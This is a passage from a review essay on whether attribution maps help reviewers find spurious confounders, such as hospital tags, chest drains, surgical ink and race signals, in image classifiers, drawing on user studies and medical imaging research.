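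The other kind of explanation ranks the training images by how much they influenced a given prediction. For a tagged hand, the spurious network's most influential training images were more often tagged. This would be informative to a reviewer who knows about the tag, but it might reassure one who doesn't, because the share of influential images from the correct class also rose. The tag appears on only one class of training images, so a network that matches images by tag will also match them by class.

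Unlike maps of test images, rankings of training images could reveal a confounder that the test images don't contain. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025), researchers added a red square to training pictures of sheep and left the test pictures clean. The network then often mistook sheep without the square for cows. The researchers mapped the influential regions of the training images, and these maps highlighted the square. As they added the square to more of the training images, accuracy on sheep fell and the square's importance in the maps rose.

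### Two hundred people rate a dog classifier

The most direct evidence about reviewers comes from Adebayo and colleagues' user study. They asked 200 people to rate how likely they were to recommend networks that classify dog breeds for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). They warned only one of two groups in advance about possible spurious signals. Participants saw SmoothGrad maps, TCAV scores, influential training images or, in the control condition, only the network's predictions. The table gives the median ratings.

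| Explanation | Normal network, not told | Normal network, told | Spurious network, not told | Spurious network, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

No explanation led uninformed participants to reject the spurious network. Telling participants about possible signals helped only with TCAV, where the median rating fell to 2. This may be because TCAV gives a score for a named concept, so a participant told about tags can look for the word. SmoothGrad's median was 3 whether or not participants were told what to look for.

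The maps did have some effect, though. Without an explanation, uninformed participants gave the spurious network a median rating of 4, the same as the normal one. With SmoothGrad they gave it a 3, a result the paper marks as statistically significant. They still gave the normal network a 4, so SmoothGrad did not just reduce their trust in general. Influential training images may have done so, since they lowered both ratings to 3. A median of 3 is not a rejection, but in a hospital it might prompt a closer look.

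The participants also differed from the imagined engineer. Only 51 of the 200 described themselves as machine-learning researchers or practitioners, 50 more reported major familiarity with the field, and 52 reported none. But their task was easier in one respect, because anyone can see that a tag is not part of a dog, while many artefacts in an X-ray look meaningful to a person without medical training.

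### A classifier in place of the reviewer

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues replied in the same year with *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022). They objected to the SSIM-based measures and replaced the human reviewer with a second neural network, which classifies each map as coming from a normal or a spurious network. The second network's accuracy is the Explainer Divergence Score, and a score of 50% means that it found nothing useful in the maps.

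The idea comes from information theory. If half the maps come from spurious networks, the lowest average loss that any such classifier can reach, in bits, is

loss = 1 − D,

where D is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a measure of how far the two collections of maps differ. If the collections are indistinguishable, D is 0 and the classifier can only guess. If they never overlap, D is 1 and it need never be wrong. In practice the trained classifiers were too imperfect for the loss to be a good estimate of D, so Cardozo and colleagues report accuracy instead.

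They tested the old and new measures on artificial maps whose quality they controlled. The ideal maps put all the weight on a planted stripe for a network that relied on the stripe, and on the object's shape for a normal network. The random maps were pure noise. The new score was 82% for the ideal maps and 51% for the noise. Known-signal detection, computed with SSIM, was 1.000 for the ideal maps and 0.965 for the noise, and 0.965 would count as excellent on the scale above.

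That looks inconsistent with the scale, since Adebayo and colleagues found a similarity of almost zero between two images of random noise. A likely reason is the constant C in the SSIM formula. Suppose two unrelated maps each have a variance of 0.0001 and C is 0.01. The factor described earlier is then 0.01/(0.0001 + 0.0001 + 0.01), or about 0.98. The score therefore depends on how the software scales the maps, and a rule such as "above 0.75 is high" may not hold in another experiment.

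For the main experiment, Cardozo and colleagues trained 100 normal and 100 spurious networks for each of three confounders: a small square, a stripe and noise over the whole image. The networks had to recognise shapes in two synthetic collections, dSprites (flat white shapes) and 3dshapes (coloured objects in a room). They trained the classifier on maps from 70 networks of each kind and tested it on maps from the other 30. The table gives its accuracy with integrated gradients. "Unrelated images" lack the confounder and belong to a class it was never paired with.

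| Confounder | dSprites, all images | dSprites, unrelated images | 3dshapes, all images | 3dshapes, unrelated images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 80% | 59% | 100% | 100% |
| Stripe | 83% | 69% | 99.6% | 99.7% |
| Noise | 72% | 61% | 98.7% | 98.4% |

Maps therefore contain information about a confounder even when it is absent from the image. Cardozo and colleagues say that the 3dshapes maps of unrelated images show no obvious sign that a person could use, yet the classifier was almost always right about them. This fits the weak cause-for-concern similarities in the hand task, because maps can differ without looking wrong.

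It is less clear that the method detects *unknown* confounders. The classifier was trained on 140 networks labelled as normal or spurious, with the same planted confounder throughout, and then tested on more networks of the same kind. An engineer with one network and no labels could not train such a classifier. It is also unclear what the classifier detected in unrelated images. Ideal maps gave only 49% on these images, because a perfect explanation of a spurious network shows nothing unusual there. Real maps did far better, so the classifier must have been using some other difference, perhaps a change in texture from training on altered images. Training the classifier on networks with squares and testing it on networks with stripes would show whether that difference is common to confounders in general.

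### Forcing the network to use the planted feature

Planting a feature doesn't guarantee that the network relies on it, or that it relies on nothing else. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2021) checked the pictures of birds on skies and dogs in bamboo and found that a network trained on them could reach high accuracy from the animals alone, so a map that highlighted the animal might have been correct.

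Their solution is to make the planted feature the only one that predicts the label. They reassign the labels at random, then add the feature to every image with a positive label. For the X-rays, this would mean tossing a coin for each patient and putting a tag on every image that came up "diseased". The lungs would no longer predict the label, so a network could do better than 50% only by using the tag. The chance of guessing at least 190 of 200 test images correctly is less than 1 in 10⁴³.

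The correct map is then known, within limits. All the importance should lie in the region where the tag is or would have been, since a network can also use the absence of a tag. Zhou and colleagues measured the share of importance in that region:

Attr% = (sum of |sᵢ| over the region) / (sum of |sᵢ| over the whole image),

where sᵢ is the score of pixel i. It should be close to 100%, however small the region is.

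One study trained 100 ResNet-34 networks to separate pairs of similar bird species, such as two kinds of tern, using images with a planted feature. The feature was a watermark, blurred edges, a dimmed centre, a stripe of shifted colour or a stripe of noise. The study then made importance maps for the 70 networks whose test accuracy passed 95%, using input gradients, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP. No method consistently put close to 100% of the importance in the regions containing the planted feature. SHAP did best, with an average of 69% in regions that covered 40% of the image, compared with the 40% expected from randomly scattered scores.

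Several further results bear on a reviewer who doesn't know what to look for:

- The maps usually identified a watermark better when it was present than when its absence decided the answer. Someone who inspects only negative predictions could easily miss it.
- As a network's accuracy rose during training, its reliance on the planted feature must have risen too, but only SHAP with watermarks showed this clearly.
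- SHAP also gave more importance to larger watermark lettering, although the networks used the small lettering as well. Zhou and colleagues point out that people need maps most for artefacts that are hard to see.

They also weakened the random relabelling, so that a fraction r of the labels stayed correct and the birds became informative again. For a perfect classifier, the Shapley value, the usual rule for dividing credit and the basis of SHAP, gives the planted feature at least 1.5 − r of the credit, which is all of it when r = 0.5 and at least 70% when r = 0.8. SHAP followed this trend for watermarks but not for the other features.

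Zhou and colleagues recommend that, before examining the real network, developers train one that is certain to use a known feature and check that their chosen method highlights it. Developers can do this without guessing the real confounder, but a method that detects reliance on a watermark may still fail to detect reliance on blur.

### Chest X-rays with increasing contamination

Sun, Koch and Baumgartner (2023), in *Right for the Wrong Reason*, varied how strongly the confounder was tied to the label. They trained networks to detect an enlarged heart in CheXpert X-rays after adding a confounder to 0%, 20%, 50%, 80% or 100% of the positive images. The confounder was a hospital tag in the lower left corner, a set of bright vertical lines or a slanted obstruction across the lower part of the image. The test images were contaminated in the same way, so accuracy rose with the share of contaminated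 images, and at 100% the networks were almost perfect.

The study compared five explanation methods on a ResNet-50: guided backpropagation, Grad-CAM, LIME, SHAP and Gifsplanation, which generates altered versions of the X-ray. It also tested Attri-Net, a classifier that produces a map for each disease and then makes its diagnosis from that map with a simple formula.

Their main measure, confounder sensitivity, is the share of the confounder's pixels that fall within the top 10% of the map. If a tag covers 400 pixels and 300 of them are in the top 10%, the score is 0.75. A second measure compares the maps of an image with and without the confounder. The two maps should differ if the network relies on the confounder. Attri-Net and SHAP came closest to the ideal on both measures. SHAP did very well with tags but poorly with the bright lines, and only Attri-Net highlighted the lines in a way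 people could interpret. Guided backpropagation gave similar sensitivity scores whether or not the training data contained the confounder.

Sun and colleagues recommend SHAP for checking an existing network, and Zhou and colleagues also ranked it highest. But the two studies agree less than they appear to, because they used different versions of SHAP, one that computes gradients and one that hides groups of pixels.

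The sensitivity measure also has a flaw at 0% contamination. Sun and colleagues counted only images in which adding the confounder changed the network's answer, and they expected a good map to score zero when the training data was clean. But if a tag changes the network's answer, a faithful map should highlight the tag, even if no training image contained one. The finding about guided backpropagation is therefore weaker evidence against that method than it appears. A perfect score is also impossible when the confounder covers more than 10% of the image.

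Attri-Net explains individual images but also learns a typical map for each disease, which could help an uninformed reviewer more than any single map. In the follow-up, *Attri-Net* (2024), researchers trained it on X-rays with the planted text "CXR-ROOM1", and the text was legible in the typical map for an enlarged heart. A reviewer wouldn't need to pick a tagged patient or know that tags exist to see it. The text also appeared faintly in the map for pulmonary oedema, probably because the two conditions often occur together. However, this only works for classifiers built like Attri-Net, and the text was easy to read partly because it was always the same.

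### Watermarks that carry no information

Inspecting the normal networks in the 2022 experiments often produced false alarms, and a newer study suggests that this is a general problem. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained networks to tell cats from dogs using 4,800 pictures of each. In the confounded version, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had a translucent watermark. In the balanced version, half of each did, so the watermark carried no information about the animal. A third version had no watermarks. The table gives the AUROC on each kind of test set, averaged over 25 training runs.

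| Training images | Confounded test images | Balanced test images | Test images without watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded | 0.923 | 0.790 | 0.863 |
| Balanced | 0.887 | 0.886 | 0.892 |
| No watermarks | 0.847 | 0.871 | 0.898 |

The networks trained on confounded images clearly relied on the watermark, while those trained on balanced images hardly did. Clark and colleagues then made maps with five methods, including integrated gradients, a version of SHAP and two versions of LRP. For each map, they divided the average importance of the watermarked area by the average for the whole image, so a score of 3 means the area is three times as important as the image average.

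Watermarked images had much higher scores than clean ones for every method and every kind of training. Whether the test image had a watermark explained more than 45% of the variation in the scores, while whether the watermark had been informative during training explained at most 3%. A reviewer who saw a watermark highlighted in a map would therefore have learned mainly that the image contained one. The maps also resembled the output of an edge detector, and the watermark became much less prominent in them when the researchers encoded bright pixels as small numbers instead of large ones.

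Part of this response may be correct. The performance of the networks trained without watermarks fell from 0.898 to 0.847 on confounded test images, so the unfamiliar mark did affect their output and a faithful map should show it. The balanced networks are a cleaner case, but they may have to process the watermark to ignore it, as with a suppressor variable. Clark and colleagues also took absolute values, which removes a possible clue, since the watermark should consistently count towards "dog" in a confounded network but not in a balanced one.

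They argue that researchers should re-examine earlier successes, naming the copyright tag on the horse photographs, because the watermark there is both conspicuous and informative. The horse finding still holds because edit tests also support it, and the deep network's maps of the same photographs show that a conspicuous tag doesn't always dominate. Without the edit tests, a map that highlights the tag would be weak evidence. A reviewer could also paste an arbitrary mark of similar size and contrast elsewhere in the image. If the map highlights that mark just as strongly, its highlighting of the tag is little evidence that the classifier relies on the tag.

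### Planted and natural confounders

These studies agree most about confounders that are known, visible and local. If an image contains a tag and the network relies on it, at least some methods usually highlight the tag. Diffuse or subtle features are harder to detect. Adebayo and colleagues found this with blur and Sun and colleagues with bright lines, and Cardozo and colleagues' classifier was least accurate with noise. None of the five studies shows that people can reliably find an unknown confounder from maps, but only one tested this with people.

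Planting a confounder makes these experiments possible, because nobody can score a map without knowing what the network uses. But planted confounders are unusual. A planted tag looks the same every time, appears on one class and has no medical meaning, and the network tested was often selected because it relies heavily on the tag. Networks with intermediate spurious scores fell into neither category, although moderate reliance may be common in practice. A natural dataset can also contain several weak confounders at once, some of them hard to separate from the core region, as gender is from facial features.

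Natural confounders could therefore be harder to find than planted ones, but not always, because reviewers may have relevant background knowledge. A radiographer, for example, may know that a certain marker is used only on portable machines, and that portable machines go to the sickest patients. Such knowledge doesn't help with an artificial stripe. Experiments with planted confounders and untrained participants therefore don't measure how much it helps reviewers.

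Researchers who plant a tag decide in advance that it is spurious, but someone has to judge whether a naturally occurring feature is. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) discusses networks that detected a viral respiratory infection from chest X-rays. The maps highlighted lung opacity, but also the left and right markers, the image edges and the outline of the heart. All of these looked the same on the maps, so telling evidence from artefact required knowing where the images came from and what radiologists examine.

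In that case the networks failed on X-rays from other sources, which confirmed the suspicion. The paper then discusses a spurious feature that accompanies the disease in every population available for testing. A classifier that relied on this feature could have perfectly faithful maps, and its accuracy would not drop in any of those populations. Researchers can always break the link between a planted tag and its label, because they created it. For a natural feature like the outline of the heart, they may have no set of images in which the link is broken.

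## What a reviewer needs to know to read a map

An attribution map shows which parts of an image influenced a classifier's output, but not what the classifier detected there or whether it should rely on it. If the map is bright over part of a lung, the classifier may have detected inflamed tissue, a tube or the image grain of a particular scanner. To tell these apart and decide which of them is a fault, a reviewer needs to know about the disease, the equipment and the history of the dataset.

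### A chest drain beside a collapsed lung

A pneumothorax is air trapped between the lung and the chest wall, which makes the lung collapse. Doctors commonly treat it with a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out. On an X-ray, the drain often runs through or close to the area where signs of the disease appear, so a map that highlights this area doesn't show whether the network is using the drain or those signs. A finer map might trace the tube, but the reviewer would still have to know what the tube is for.

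The drain is strong statistical evidence of a pneumothorax. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues studied a network trained on ChestX-ray14, the public NIH collection, in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019). They found that 80% of the pneumothorax images in the test set contained a drain. A program that detected only drains would find all of those images but miss every patient still waiting for treatment. Those patients most need a correct answer, because an untreated pneumothorax can kill. The drain might be acceptable evidence if the task were to sort an archive of old X-rays by diagnosis.

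A radiologist discovered the problem by reviewing the network's mistakes rather than its maps. Many of the pneumothoraces the network missed were in patients without a drain. The radiologist then labelled the test images by whether they showed a drain. The AUROC was 0.94 for pneumothoraces with a drain and 0.77 for those without, compared with 0.87 overall.

This gap may not be entirely due to reliance on the drain. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also expected the network to do better on images with drains because their labels were more accurate. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) later examined why networks detect pneumothorax better in one sex than the other. Drains were not equally common in men and women. In the CheXpert collection, the difference in performance was significant (p < 0.001), but not after the researchers balanced the two groups by drain (p > 0.1). They conclude that reliance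 on drains causes a large part of the gap between the sexes. A non-significant difference doesn't prove that the gap has closed, but this change would be hard to explain if the network ignored drains.

### Hospital markers in pneumonia X-rays

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained networks on X-rays from the NIH Clinical Center and Mount Sinai Hospital in New York. At Mount Sinai, 34.2% of the images were labelled as pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at the NIH. Recognising the hospital would therefore help a network predict the label.

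A short calculation shows how useful. About 91.5% of all the pneumonia images came from Mount Sinai, but only 20.1% of the other images did. If a program gives every Mount Sinai image a high score and every NIH image a low one, its AUROC is

0.5 + 0.5 × (0.915 − 0.201) = 0.857.

Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 for such a program on their test images. It never looks at a lung.

Their network, trained on both hospitals, scored 0.931 on the mixed test set. It scored much lower within each hospital, 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH, because identifying the hospital doesn't help when all the patients come from the same one. It scored 0.815 on X-rays from a third source, in Indiana.

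To test the explanation, they built training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and changed only how the pneumonia cases were divided between the two. When 5% of the patients from each hospital had pneumonia, the AUROC was 0.739 on new images from the same hospitals and 0.732 on images from Indiana. When the rates were 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, the AUROC rose to 0.899 on the same hospitals and fell to 0.641 on Indiana. This is strong evidence, obtained without any maps, that the networks used an image's hospital of origin to predict pneumonia.

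The paper includes maps that highlight a metal token in the corner of the X-ray. Technicians place these tokens on the patient to mark left or right, and their style varies between hospitals. But the maps come from a separate network trained to recognise the hospital. They show how a network can identify the hospital, but they don't show that the pneumonia network used the token.

The hospital could be identified without the token. The maps divided each image into 49 cells, and on average 35.7 of them were each enough to identify an NIH image with at least 95% certainty. A pneumonia network could therefore identify the hospital from inside the lungs, and its map would highlight the lungs, as a reviewer would hope.

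Within Mount Sinai, the department where an X-ray was taken was another cue. A network could tell portable X-rays taken on inpatient wards from those taken in the emergency department with 100% accuracy, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the emergency images had distinctive text and were stored with inverted colours, so that air appeared white. Zech and colleagues noticed this only after looking through the images by hand. Someone who saw only the highlighted regions might have missed the inversion, even though it is obvious in the full images.

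### One heart outline, two verdicts

The early COVID-19 detectors were trained on data in which an image's source nearly determined its label. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks in the same way to find out what they learned. The positive images were 408 X-rays from a public collection drawn from scientific publications and websites, and the negatives came from ChestX-ray14. Any systematic difference between the two sources therefore matched the label perfectly. On X-rays from hospitals in Spain, the networks lost half of their predictive performance.

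As with the respiratory-infection networks described earlier, the maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but also left and right markers, the image edges and the outline of the heart. Arrows and the diaphragm stood out too. DeGrave and colleagues needed several kinds of outside knowledge to interpret them:

- The markers differed in style between the two sources.
- The arrows occurred only in the collection that drew on publications, where people add arrows to figures.
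- Radiologists don't routinely use the diaphragm or the heart outline to look for COVID-19.
- A patient's position and the direction of the X-ray beam change how these structures look.

They then tested the classifier on edited images. Swapping the markers between a positive and a negative image changed the predictions more than swapping random patches of the same size. Moving the collarbone area to the top edge of the image, where it tended to be in the positive images, raised the predicted odds of COVID-19.

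Their conclusion about the heart outline rests more on judgement. *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays* (2024) also found the margins of the heart highlighted, but listed them among the clinically relevant regions. Both groups could be right about their own networks. A network might use the blurred edge that cloudiness in the neighbouring lung can cause, which would be real evidence of disease, or the heart's apparent size, which depends partly on the direction of the beam and would be a confounder. A map that highlights the edge of the heart doesn't show which of these the network used.

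The 2024 study also shows that what a reviewer sees depends on the type of map. Its Grad-CAM maps mainly covered the lower lungs and the heart margins. Finer gradient maps of the same network highlighted similar regions, but also tubes, monitor wires and writing on the X-rays.

### Surgical ink around moles

Before removing a suspicious mole, doctors often mark the skin around it with gentian violet, a purple ink. A network trained on photographs of such moles could learn to associate the ink with melanoma. Winkler, Fink and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance*, using three sets of images, each showing 130 moles or melanomas. The network they tested was a product already approved as a medical device in Europe.

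Healio's *avoid skin markings in dermoscopic images for analysis training* (2019) reports that purple ink markings on the skin raised a network's melanoma scores and significantly lowered its specificity, so it wrongly flagged more harmless moles. A reviewer can see the ink without medical knowledge, but needs to know that doctors tend to apply it to moles they already suspect, so it may reflect a doctor's opinion.

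The same ink may matter less in another dataset. *Discrimination Between Invasive and In Situ Melanomas Using Clinical Close-Up Images* (2021) kept photographs with surgical markings in its data, arguing that every lesion in the study had needed removal and none was benign, so the ink could not distinguish benign lesions from malignant ones. It acknowledged a theoretical risk that doctors had outlined thicker melanomas more often, in which case the ink would again predict the label. Settling this would require records of who marked which lesions and why.

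### Snow behind the wolves

The 2016 paper that introduced LIME included a well-known test of whether maps help people find a confounder, which *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues, 2020) describes. Marco Túlio Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies on pictures in which only the wolves had snow behind them. Participants said whether they trusted the classifier after seeing some of its predictions, and their trust fell when they then saw which parts of the images had driven those predictions.

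Alqaraawi and colleagues point out that the classifier was simple and its bias obvious. The participants already had the knowledge they needed, because everyone recognises snow and knows it isn't part of a wolf. The same people also answered both times, and some may have grown more doubtful simply because the researchers asked them again.

Alqaraawi and colleagues ran a harder test with 64 participants who had technical backgrounds. The network recognised 20 kinds of object in photographs. For each of 14 new photographs, participants studied 12 similar examples and the network's outputs for them, then predicted whether the network would detect a cat or a horse in the new one. Half of the participants also saw layer-wise relevance propagation maps of the examples.

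People with maps predicted 60.7% of the network's answers correctly, and people without them 55.1% (p = 0.045), a difference of less than one answer over 14 photographs. The network reported the animal in ten of the 14, so someone who always answered "yes" would have scored 71%. The participants couldn't have known this, but scoring below 71% shows how little they understood about the network.

The maps had a larger effect on what people noticed. When participants listed the features they thought the network used, 83.9% of those listed by people with maps were things a map can highlight, such as ears or legs, compared with 54.6% for people without maps. The rest were general properties such as background, colour or image quality. Alqaraawi and colleagues suggest that maps might lead people to overlook them. If so, maps like these could make a reviewer less likely to suspect a change in brightness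 or contrast.

### What 68 user studies found

*How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024) reviewed 68 user studies of saliency maps from 52 publications. Of the 47 studies that compared people with and without maps, 55% found some benefit in at least one comparison, 30% found some harm and 70% found no effect, with some studies reporting more than one of these. Maps rarely helped people classify images themselves, and helped most consistently when people had to detect a bias in the network.

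This is encouraging for the search for confounders, but the benefit has limits:

- In one study, maps helped people recognise that a network relied on an artefact, but were less useful for establishing that it did not.
- Only Grad-CAM helped in that study. With integrated gradients, people did no better than chance.
- In another, maps did not always let people tell whether a network was using the picture or a caption written on it.
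- When a map highlighted an informative region, people tended to infer that the network's answer was correct.

Müller also counts two studies by Adebayo and colleagues as evidence of a benefit, although participants in those studies who saw maps did not fully reject the biased networks.

At least 62% of the studies in the review used laypeople, and only six used experts in the subject of the images. Müller searched the literature in February 2024 and found only one study that compared levels of such expertise. In it, more experienced radiologists looking for broken bones benefited more from detailed maps, while less experienced ones did better with ordinary heatmaps than with maps coloured red and blue by diagnosis. The study measured how well people diagnosed fractures and did not test whether more experienced radiologists are more likely to notice that a network relies on a confounder.

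Maps can also mislead experts. In a study of medical images, maps led physicians to diagnose disease in healthy patients. Diagnosis is a different task from auditing a network, but the result suggests that doctors can read too much into a highlighted region.

### Suspicious maps from a balanced network

In a standard example of a map exposing bias, Selvaraju and colleagues used Grad-CAM on a network trained to tell doctors from nurses, and the maps highlighted faces and hair. Tong and Kagal (2020), in *Investigating Bias in Image Classification using Model Explanations*, asked how often such maps appear when the network was not trained on biased data.

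One study trained five networks to tell doctors from nurses. The first was trained on only male doctors and female nurses, the last on only female doctors and male nurses, and the middle one on equal numbers of men and women in each profession. The study then examined 200 Grad-CAM maps from each network and counted a map as suspicious if it highlighted the face, head, hair or headwear associated with one gender. The accuracy gap below is the average difference in accuracy between the gender that the training data favoured and the other gender.

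| Men among the doctors : men among the nurses | Accuracy gap | Suspicious maps | Errors in images with suspicious maps | Errors overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All : none | 19 points | 38 of 200 (19%) | 50% | 30% |
| 75% : 25% | 4 points | 40 of 200 (20%) | 33% | 23% |
| 50% : 50% | 4 points | 32 of 200 (16%) | 22% | 22% |
| 25% : 75% | 9 points | 36 of 200 (18%) | 22% | 24% |
| None : all | 26 points | 38 of 200 (19%) | 37% | 27% |

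(For the balanced network, the paper prints a gap of 2 points, but its own accuracy figures give 4.)

The balanced network produced almost as many suspicious maps as the worst networks (32 versus 38 out of 200), and the difference could easily be chance. A reviewer who has only one network therefore learns very little from a map that highlights a nurse's face about whether gender affects the answer. The balanced network may have used faces for other reasons, such as glasses or a surgical mask, since Tong and Kagal controlled only for gender and skin colour.

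The errors are more informative. In the two most biased networks, images with suspicious maps had clearly higher error rates than the other test images, while in the balanced network the rates were the same. The numbers are small, but they support starting with the mistakes, which is how the radiologist found the chest drains.

### Accepting the expected organ and condemning useful context

Confirmation bias is the tendency to read new evidence as support for what one already believes. A reviewer who expects a network to be sound can too easily accept a map that covers the right organ, while one who expects a confounder can mistake legitimate evidence for a fault.

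Published work on COVID-19 contains examples of the former. *"KAIZEN" method realizing implementation of deep-learning models for COVID-19 CT diagnosis* (2024) cites DeGrave and colleagues' warning that testing on external data is not enough, and uses gradient maps as a further check. The maps highlighted ground-glass opacities (hazy areas in the lung) and nodules, both in COVID-19 patients and in patients with other kinds of pneumonia. They therefore show that the network responds to abnormal tissue, but not how it tells COVID-19 from other pneumonia.

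A map can also look plausible when there is a known bias. In *Impact of Lung Segmentation on the Diagnosis and Explanation of COVID-19* (2021), the relevance maps of Bassi and Attux's classifier matched the areas that radiologists considered important, but the paper's experiments showed that the databases had introduced a bias.

The opposite mistake is easiest to see in everyday photographs. In Alqaraawi and colleagues' study, one map of a correctly recognised train highlighted the lines beneath it, which suggests that the network had learned to use rails. By Singla and Feizi's definition, rails are spurious because they are not part of a train. But nearly all trains stand on rails, and the rails are useful evidence when fog or a platform hides most of the train. They become a problem if the network labels an empty track "train". Another map from the study highlighted rail-like edges in a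 photograph that the network had wrongly labelled "train", which suggests that this can happen.

In medicine, one disease is often legitimate evidence for another. Cooke and colleagues trained a network on edited X-rays to stop it from using unrelated findings. It still predicted pneumonia too often when they added a lung mass, and an enlarged heart too often when they added fluid in the lungs. They note that both links make clinical sense, since pneumonia is common in people with lung cancer and heart trouble is the typical cause of fluid in the lungs. But the links in the network's predictions were stronger than radiologists' readings of the images justified.

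The training had also overcorrected. Each edited image contained only one added finding, and the network learned to underpredict a disease when another was present. If a reviewer treats all context as a confounder and has engineers train the network to ignore it, the network could miss the second illness in a patient who has two.

Professional developers show a related bias. In interviews that Müller reviews, some found an apparent problem in a few maps and then stopped looking for other problems. A reviewer who notices a striking hospital tag could likewise miss a less visible confounder in the same images.

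### What helps, and what researchers have tested

The best-supported improvement is to show what the network has detected as well as where. In every study in Müller's review that added this kind of information to maps, people did better than with maps alone. One way to provide it is to put the map next to other images that strongly activate the same internal feature. If the highlighted patch beside the lung is a drain, the other images should contain drains too, but the reviewer still has to know that a drain is a treatment.

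Starting from the errors has also worked, at least for the chest drains, and software can do part of the searching. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues grouped the pneumothorax images by their internal features and compared the group with the most errors to the one with the fewest. Drains appeared in 17% of the images in the high-error group and 84% in the low-error group, a difference a radiologist would probably notice. On X-rays of bones and joints, the same method failed to separate the images with metal implants, which made up 29% of one group and 26% of the other.

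Acquisition metadata (where, when and with what equipment each image was taken) can reveal a confounder that nobody would see on a map. DeGrave and colleagues recommend publishing it routinely. If the scanner manufacturer had been listed for each X-ray, Zech and colleagues could have compared pneumonia rates by manufacturer without first noticing the inverted colours. But hospitals don't record everything. ChestX-ray14, for example, had no labels for drains, so a radiologist had to add them. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that dividing images by recorded attributes misses any characteristic of the image signal that is missing from the clinical logs.

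Reviewers can also write down what they expect before they see any maps. Tong and Kagal propose that experts in the subject list the features associated with each suspected bias, including indirect ones such as footwear. In their own list, they counted a hijab as a sign of gender but not a surgical cap, which both men and women wear. Without such a list, a reviewer could wait until after seeing the map to decide whether a feature counts as a sign of the bias.

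Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tested a related idea by having a radiologist divide hip fractures into types and then measuring a network's performance on each. The network detected 98.1% of fractures overall, but only 90.0% of the subtle ones and 91.1% of those in a less common location. A detailed list can therefore reveal a weakness that isn't visible in the average, but it can't cover a confounder that its author hasn't thought of. The study also doesn't show that a list makes people judge maps more fairly. To test that directly, researchers could give two groups of reviewers the same maps, some from networks known to be sound, and ask only one group to commit to its criteria in advance.

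It makes sense for a medical expert and an engineer to review the maps together, because the cases above required both kinds of knowledge. The expert knows what a drain or a purple outline means, and the engineer knows how the images were combined and what each type of map can miss. None of the user studies described here compared such a pair with either person alone. The main evidence for pairing them is that mixed teams made several of the discoveries. Oakden-Rayner, a radiologist, worked with computer scientists, and Zech's co-authors came from hospital departments and a technology company. This evidence is weak, because nobody knows how many mixed teams have looked at a map and missed the confounder.

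## Confounders that are invisible or spread over the whole image

Even a faithful attribution map may show nothing unusual when the confounder is diffuse, like scanner noise, or invisible, like the signs of a patient's race in an X-ray. For example, blur deliberately added to images as a confounder was hard to find on the maps, even for a reviewer who knew about it.

Suppose a scanner leaves a faint grain in all nine squares of a 3 × 3 grid, and a network can recognise the scanner from any one of them. Its score is

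S = min(1, g₁ + g₂ + … + g₉),

where gᵢ is 1 if square i contains the grain. Covering one square leaves the score at 1, so an occlusion map is blank. Integrated gradients with a grain-free baseline gives every square 1/9, so that map is uniform. Both maps are correct, but neither would make a reviewer think of the scanner. Clustering methods such as SpRAy have the same difficulty, because they group maps by where they are bright.

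A confounder can also lie inside the core region. *Mask of Truth* tested networks on medical images with different parts masked and found strong evidence of shortcut learning on chest X-rays. For glaucoma in retinal photographs, it found no sign of shortcut learning in the networks' performance, but it notes that a network can focus on the correct region and still use the wrong feature there.

### Race in X-rays, CT scans and mammograms

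*AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues, 2022) used three large collections of chest X-rays to show that networks can recognise patients' self-reported race. The AUROC for recognising Black patients was 0.94 to 0.99 on new images from the collection used for training and 0.96 to 0.98 on images from the other two. On mammograms it was 0.81.

They then tested possible explanations. Body-mass index alone predicted race with an AUROC of 0.55, disease labels reached at most 0.61, and a combination of age, sex, disease and body build reached 0.65. After they clipped the brightest pixels to remove information about bone density, the X-ray networks still scored 0.94 to 0.96. The networks could also predict race from images filtered to keep only fine detail, even when the radiologists on the team could not tell that the pictures were X-rays.

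The signal also had no clear location, much like the scanner grain in the example. Gichoya and colleagues divided the X-rays into a 3 × 3 grid and found that removing any one square made little difference to how well the model predicted race. In most cases, the model could predict race from a single square almost as well as from the whole image.

Attribution maps did not help, because no region consistently drove the predictions. When Gichoya and colleagues covered the highlighted regions, the AUROC fell but stayed at 0.67 or above. This suggests that those regions contained part of the signal, although missingness bias may explain some of the fall.

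One result suggests that disease may matter more than the other tests imply. After training on data with an equal distribution of diseases, the AUROC was only 0.75, although a smaller training set could have the same effect. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* also found a weaker signal for race in ultrasound videos of the heart. Networks predicted age and sex well, including at other institutions, but their predictions of race were less accurate and did not transfer well. The study's experiments suggest that the networks were inferring race from known confounders.

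The researchers trained these networks to predict race, so the results do not show that a disease classifier relies on it. Gichoya and colleagues argue that diagnostic models appear to use race, but acknowledge that their study did not establish any new differences in performance between racial groups.

### Hip fractures and scanners

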